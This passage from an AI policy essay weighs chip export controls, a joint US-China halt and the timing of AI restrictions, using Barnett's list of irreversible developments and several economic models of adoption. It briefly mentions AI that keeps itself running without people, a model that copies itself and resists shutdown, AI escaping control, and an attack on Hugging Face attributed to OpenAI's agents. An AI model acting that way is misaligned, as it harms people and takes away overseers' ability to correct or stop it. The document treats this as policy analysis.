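Castro also warns that China would keep developing AI if the US stopped, so a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage without removing the danger. AI companies often make a similar argument. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the US and its allies must stay ahead because authoritarian governments could use AI for repression on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic would profit from policies based on that view. The AI Now Institute complains that talk of an arms race makes any restraint on corporate power look unpatriotic.

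American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of whether limits on chips can hold back a rival. They began in October 2022, partly to slow China's progress, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued rules to regulate access to AI chips worldwide. At about the same time, the Chinese company DeepSeek released competitive, low-cost open models, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*.

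Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* concludes that China, constrained largely by the controls, has focused on spreading cheap open-weight models that are close to the frontier. In July 2026, after nearly four years of controls, Alexander expected open-weight models, most of them Chinese, to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within six to twelve months.

This does not show that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how far China would have come with unlimited chips. Smugglers have also evaded the controls on a large scale, and American policy has wavered. A truce between Trump and Xi Jinping in October 2025 left the controls in place, but within days Trump signalled that he would allow limited Nvidia sales and then changed his mind, as Sehgal and Harrison report in *Drawing The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (2025). The rules of January 2026 were part of a plan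 to sell China certain chips after all.

The record suggests that a large state can stay close to the frontier with fewer chips. It may also weaken the case for a compute cap, because a shortage of chips gives companies a reason to develop efficient methods that make a cap less effective. A treaty with inspections would be a different case, because China would have agreed to it.

### Stopping together, or deterring each other

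How far controls would set a country back in the AI race depends on how strict they are. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that safety rules have too small an effect on the race to matter. The blog Strange Loop Canon cites his estimate that the American proposals would add 1 to 2 percent to developers' costs, and disputes it. If the rules slowed American companies by 2 percent, they would lose about a week a year. A pause by the US alone would set it back much further, perhaps by its whole lead over China.

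Advocates of a halt therefore want the US and China to stop together. An agreement would protect each country's position while it held back, and would reduce the danger instead of moving it abroad. The milder plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, also depends on both governments.

But countries that share a danger can still disagree about who should be ahead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The draft halt has this second problem, because it would let each side keep its existing models and so preserve whatever lead the US had when the halt took effect.

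Some strategists would rely on mutual deterrence instead. Each power would threaten to use cyberattacks, or force if necessary, to sabotage any attempt by the other to build superintelligence first. Neither would have to sign a treaty or admit inspectors, but each would need to detect the other's progress in time. Without a shared understanding of what counted as an attempt, an attack on a data centre could start a war. Deterrence would also do little about a breakthrough in methods if spies could not detect it.

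### Which control carries which cost

A reporting duty is such a light burden that a modest chance of useful warning can justify it. A research ban could slow science and let officials decide what people may study, so its supporters need much stronger evidence that the danger is real and that the ban would work.

| Control | Benefits forgone | Small firms and universities | Who gains power | Ground lost to rivals |
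|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Almost none | Paperwork, mainly for large developers | Officials learn more but cannot stop a model | Almost none |
| Testing | Short delays | Little, if the threshold stays well above their models | Regulators, modestly | Perhaps days or weeks a year |
| Licensing | Models that arrive late or never | Heavy for newcomers | Regulators and companies that already have permission | Depends on how quickly officials decide |
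| Compute cap | Whatever larger models would have provided | Light if the cap is high, heavy if governments keep lowering it | Owners of existing models and the governments that inspect chips | The whole lead if one country acts alone, much less under an enforced treaty |
| Research restriction | Better methods, including some that would make AI safer | Heaviest for universities and developers of open models | Officials who decide what scientists may study | Large if a rival cheats, because research is hard to detect |
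| Ban on superintelligence | The cures and growth it might bring | Almost none if the definition is narrow, severe if it covers today's models | Whoever interprets the definition | Possibly decisive if a rival builds it and keeps control |

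## Is it worse to act too early or too late?

A government that restricts AI too early gives up useful technology to avoid a danger that may not exist, while one that waits too long may no longer be able to restrict AI at all. People who call a control premature think that acting too early is the worse mistake, or at least the more likely one.

### Why wait, and when waiting fails

The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains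 that knowledge of a technology's social effects comes late because early designs keep changing and the effects appear only once people use the technology widely and build their lives around it.

Economists have a standard argument for waiting. Suppose a government can cap AI training this year or decide in two years, when it will know more. If it waits and the danger turns out to be small, it saves the whole cost of the cap. If the danger turns out to be large, it can still impose the cap and has lost only two years of protection. The chance to decide later is worth something, so a control has to do better than break even to be worth adopting today.

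But this argument assumes that no catastrophe happens in those two years and that the cap would still work at the end of them. If a developer has published a dangerous model by then, or smugglers have spread chips that nobody can trace, the government will have fewer ways to act on what it has learned. In that case, waiting removes the option it was meant to preserve, so the same reasoning favours acting early.

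### How governments could lose the ability to act

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI even if they wanted to, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He assumes governments would want something like the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need much less training compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can keep itself running without people |
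| Difficult | Chips that governments cannot trace; chip production in many more places; training spread over small sites; failed restrictions on research; economies that depend on AI; a war or a shift in power between states |
| Reversible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; unwillingness to punish cheats |

In Barnett's judgement, three of the five political obstacles are reversible, but only one of the ten technical ones is. States that now refuse inspections might change their minds, as the US and the Soviet Union did when they let each other monitor nuclear sites. By then, however, they might no longer have the technical means to enforce an agreement.

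A dangerous model is hard to get rid of because it is easy to copy. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training produces many copies. A government that deleted them all could not prove it to a rival. Inspectors would then have to watch every small cluster capable of running the model, because a model that may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett doubts that even knocking out electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse would reliably stop a model that could copy itself and resist shutdown.

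He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a more dangerous one. By that definition, governments could lose control well before anyone built a superintelligence. They might not notice, because nobody knows how many untraced chips would be too many, or can measure whether a model is capable enough to start a runaway research process. Barnett therefore wants governments to take five fairly cheap steps now:

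- Track existing chips, build location checks into new ones, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- Keep chip production concentrated, partly through export controls on the machines that make chips.
- Fund research on chip monitoring, so that a future halt could leave ordinary inference running.
- Make developers report their models' abilities, their incidents and their stocks of chips, and protect whistleblowers.
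- Start exchanging information between the US and China, for example on the locations of large data centres.

These steps are meant to let governments stop a training run later, much like Carlsmith's proposal to build the brakes, but none of them would stop one on its own. Steering small users towards rented chips, however, would strengthen the cloud companies that already own most AI compute, and officials could misuse a system that located every chip. The steps would also do little about the developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. A government might learn from reporting that a dangerous model was coming, but it would need further powers to prevent it, and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime.

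### Controls can be hard to undo too

Environmental economists have studied a similar problem. A power station that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke proves harmless. Pommeret and Prieur's *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* explains that such irreversible costs favour weaker or later rules, while irreversible environmental damage favours stricter or earlier ones. Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* notes that the cost of the policy often matters more than the damage. But that result comes from research on environmental damage, and may not hold when the possible damage is human extinction.

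With AI, the main worry is about institutions rather than equipment. An agency acquires staff and a budget, and officials who can inspect every data centre may find new uses for that power. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, including enforcement that gradually becomes totalitarian and a brief moratorium that becomes a permanent ban. He suggests that a ban could become permanent without anyone intending it, if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades and each generation of them postpones the launch of superintelligence again. A single world authority would not face the competition that would normally end the delay.

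Pausing too early could also make it harder to pause later. If nothing bad happened, people might conclude that the warnings had been foolish and refuse to pause again when it mattered. And if chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance suddenly once the pause ended, leaving society less time to adapt than steady progress would.

Some controls have lasted much longer than others. The US government could still use its 1946 nuclear secrecy law to stop a magazine article 33 years later. Biden's reporting rule for large training runs lasted 15 months, and the government lifted its order against Anthropic's newest models after 18 days. A president can easily drop a rule that another president imposed alone. The draft international halt would be much harder to end, because either the US or China could veto any change. The risk that a control becomes permanent is therefore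 a serious objection to an international halt but a weak one to a reporting rule.

### What the economic models assume

Several economists and Bostrom have used formal models to study how fast a society should adopt a promising but dangerous technology. Their answers differ largely because they assume different things about how people discover the danger and what people can undo.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn simply by waiting, however little they use the technology. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In their example, the chance starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years, the chance has fallen to:

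(0.2 × e⁻¹) ÷ (0.2 × e⁻¹ + 0.8) ≈ 8 percent

In the model, half of the industries using the technology cannot give it up if disaster comes, so it is best to adopt it gradually, starting where it could do the least harm. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. The more productive technology should spread more slowly because its potential for damage grows with its abilities. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too fast, since they bear only part of the damage. The model covers harms such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and how widely people use AI, so it does not directly support a cap on training.

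Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms appear only when people use a product. In his model, wider use makes it more likely that regulators will discover a problem. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a technology brings 1 unit of benefit a year and has a 40 percent chance of also doing 3 units of harm a year. Using it everywhere for one year has an expected value of:

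1 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.2

But during that year people learn whether the technology is harmful. If they can then abandon a harmful technology, the second year is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, for a total of 0.4, and the trial is worthwhile. If they are stuck with it, the second year is worth another −0.2, the total is −0.4, and they should not have tried it on that scale. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that optimists should slow down to learn first, while pessimists may still want a limited trial. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments instead of a pause. Such experiments are sensible for a tutoring program or a social media algorithm, but much less so for a system that might escape control during the experiment.

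In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones leaves out learning. He assumes that everyone knows the risk and that extinction is final, and asks only how much risk economic growth is worth. In his example, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. If every doubling of income adds equally to people's wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years. Survivors would be 55 times richer, but there would be a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should never start, under either assumption about income. The best policy can therefore depend on small differences in the yearly risk, and nobody knows what that risk actually is. Jones adds that delay might be best if safety research could reduce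 the risk in the meantime.

Bostrom's model includes such research, and weighs the falling risk against the deaths that occur during the wait. His formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

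Waiting achieves little if safety research hardly reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if it reduces the risk very fast. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have the real system to study. He would therefore move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. With good tests, he would launch the system if it kept passing and keep working on it if it failed, instead of setting a fixed date.

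This plan works only if people can control the finished system while they study it. Barnett thinks creating such a system would be almost impossible to reverse, so governments may have lost their chance to act by the time Bostrom would pause. Bostrom also told critics that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only people now alive, and he offers the calculation as one part of a fuller view.

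In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by waiting and by expanding it, and whose expansion nobody can reverse. They look for the policy with the best worst-case outcome when the regulator does not know what the developer has learned or exactly what it wants. That policy is a speed limit, which caps how far the developer may expand the technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. A developer that privately discovers a danger can go slower, but none can go faster than the public evidence justifies. Of the policies with the same worst-case outcome, the speed limit is also the only one that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon. The result supports a cap that regulators revise regularly over one that is fixed permanently.

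| Model | How people learn about the danger | What they cannot undo | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Use of the technology in some industries | Adopt gradually |
| Gans | By using it, or in a laboratory | Use of the technology, in one version | Speed up if use is reversible and reveals harm; otherwise be more cautious |
| Jones | They already know the risk | Extinction | Depends on the risk and the value of extra income |
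| Bostrom | By testing the system, in one version | A failed launch | Usually a short delay |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | By waiting and by expanding it | Any expansion | A speed limit that changes with the evidence |

In all these models, a government that waits can still block whatever it has not yet allowed. None includes the loss of control that Barnett describes.

### Putting a price on acting early

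A simpler calculation can include that loss. Suppose a government can adopt a control now or wait for a warning, such as a serious accident. Acting early is worth its extra cost, C, if:

C < e × L × (p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂)

- L is the loss that a catastrophe would cause.
- e is the share of the risk that the control removes.
- p₁ is the chance of a catastrophe without any warning.
- p₂ is the chance of a catastrophe after a warning, if nobody acts on it.
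- q is the chance that control is still feasible after the warning.

A government that waits has no protection against a catastrophe that comes without warning, so the formula counts p₁ in full. After a warning, the government can still adopt the same control with probability q. Acting early therefore helps in those cases only when the government couldn't have adopted the control later, so the formula multiplies p₂ by 1 − q.

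The numbers below are invented, and real estimates of these probabilities are little better than guesses. In every row, the control halves the risk (e = 0.5).

| Person | p₁ | p₂ | q | Most that early control is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 1% | 5% | 0.7 | 1.25% of L |
| Sceptical | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.0175% of L |
| Worried about the danger but relaxed about timing | 0.01% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.13% of L |
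| Certain of a warning and of being able to act on it | 0 | 5% | 1 | Nothing |

The worried person would pay about 70 times as much as the sceptic to act early. Part of the gap comes from p₂, but the third person has the same p₂ as the worried person and would pay only about a tenth as much. The last person would pay nothing, however large p₂ was. So p₂ matters to whether a control is worth having at all, but disputes about when to adopt it are mainly about p₁ and q.

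If AI progresses gradually, q might rise. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people would then be able to see the danger in existing systems, which would make an agreement between the US and China more plausible than it looks today (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). But Barnett's untraced chips and better algorithms would lower q, and so would a sudden acceleration of AI research, which would leave less time between the warning and the catastrophe. A warning also helps only if governments treat it as one, and no government has capped training in response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

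If a life is valued at $10 million, as in the previous section, these limits mean that the worried person should accept an extra cost of up to $125,000 for each member of the population, and the sceptic up to $1,750. Suppose that all the income lost to a ten-year cap on training, as estimated in that section, is an extra cost of acting early. The worried person should then support the cap if AI would otherwise have raised growth to 2.1 or 3 percent a year, but not if it would have raised it to 10 percent. The sceptic should reject the cap in all three cases. Both people should accept a reporting rule that costs almost nothing. Counting future generations would raise both limits.

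The control itself might also do lasting harm. Let h be the extra chance that acting early leads to a permanent dictatorship, and H the loss if it does. The condition becomes:

C + (h × H) < e × L × (p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂)

If such a dictatorship would be as bad as extinction, H equals L. Even a control with no other drawbacks would then be a mistake for the worried person if h were above 1 in 80. For the sceptic, the limit would be about 1 in 5,700. But h has to be measured against the chance of dictatorship without early controls. A frightened government might introduce harsher controls after a disaster than it would have designed beforehand, in which case acting early could make dictatorship less likely.

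Barnett's cheaper steps would work by raising q. If they raised it from 0.7 to 0.9, they would be worth 0.5 percent of L to the worried person:

0.5 × 5% × 0.2 = 0.5%

That is $50,000 a person. For the sceptic, raising q from 0.95 to 0.99 would be worth 0.01 percent of L, or $1,000 a person. Registering chips and reporting on frontier models would probably still cost less than that. But the sceptic should reject even these steps if they made a permanent dictatorship more likely by over 1 in 10,000.
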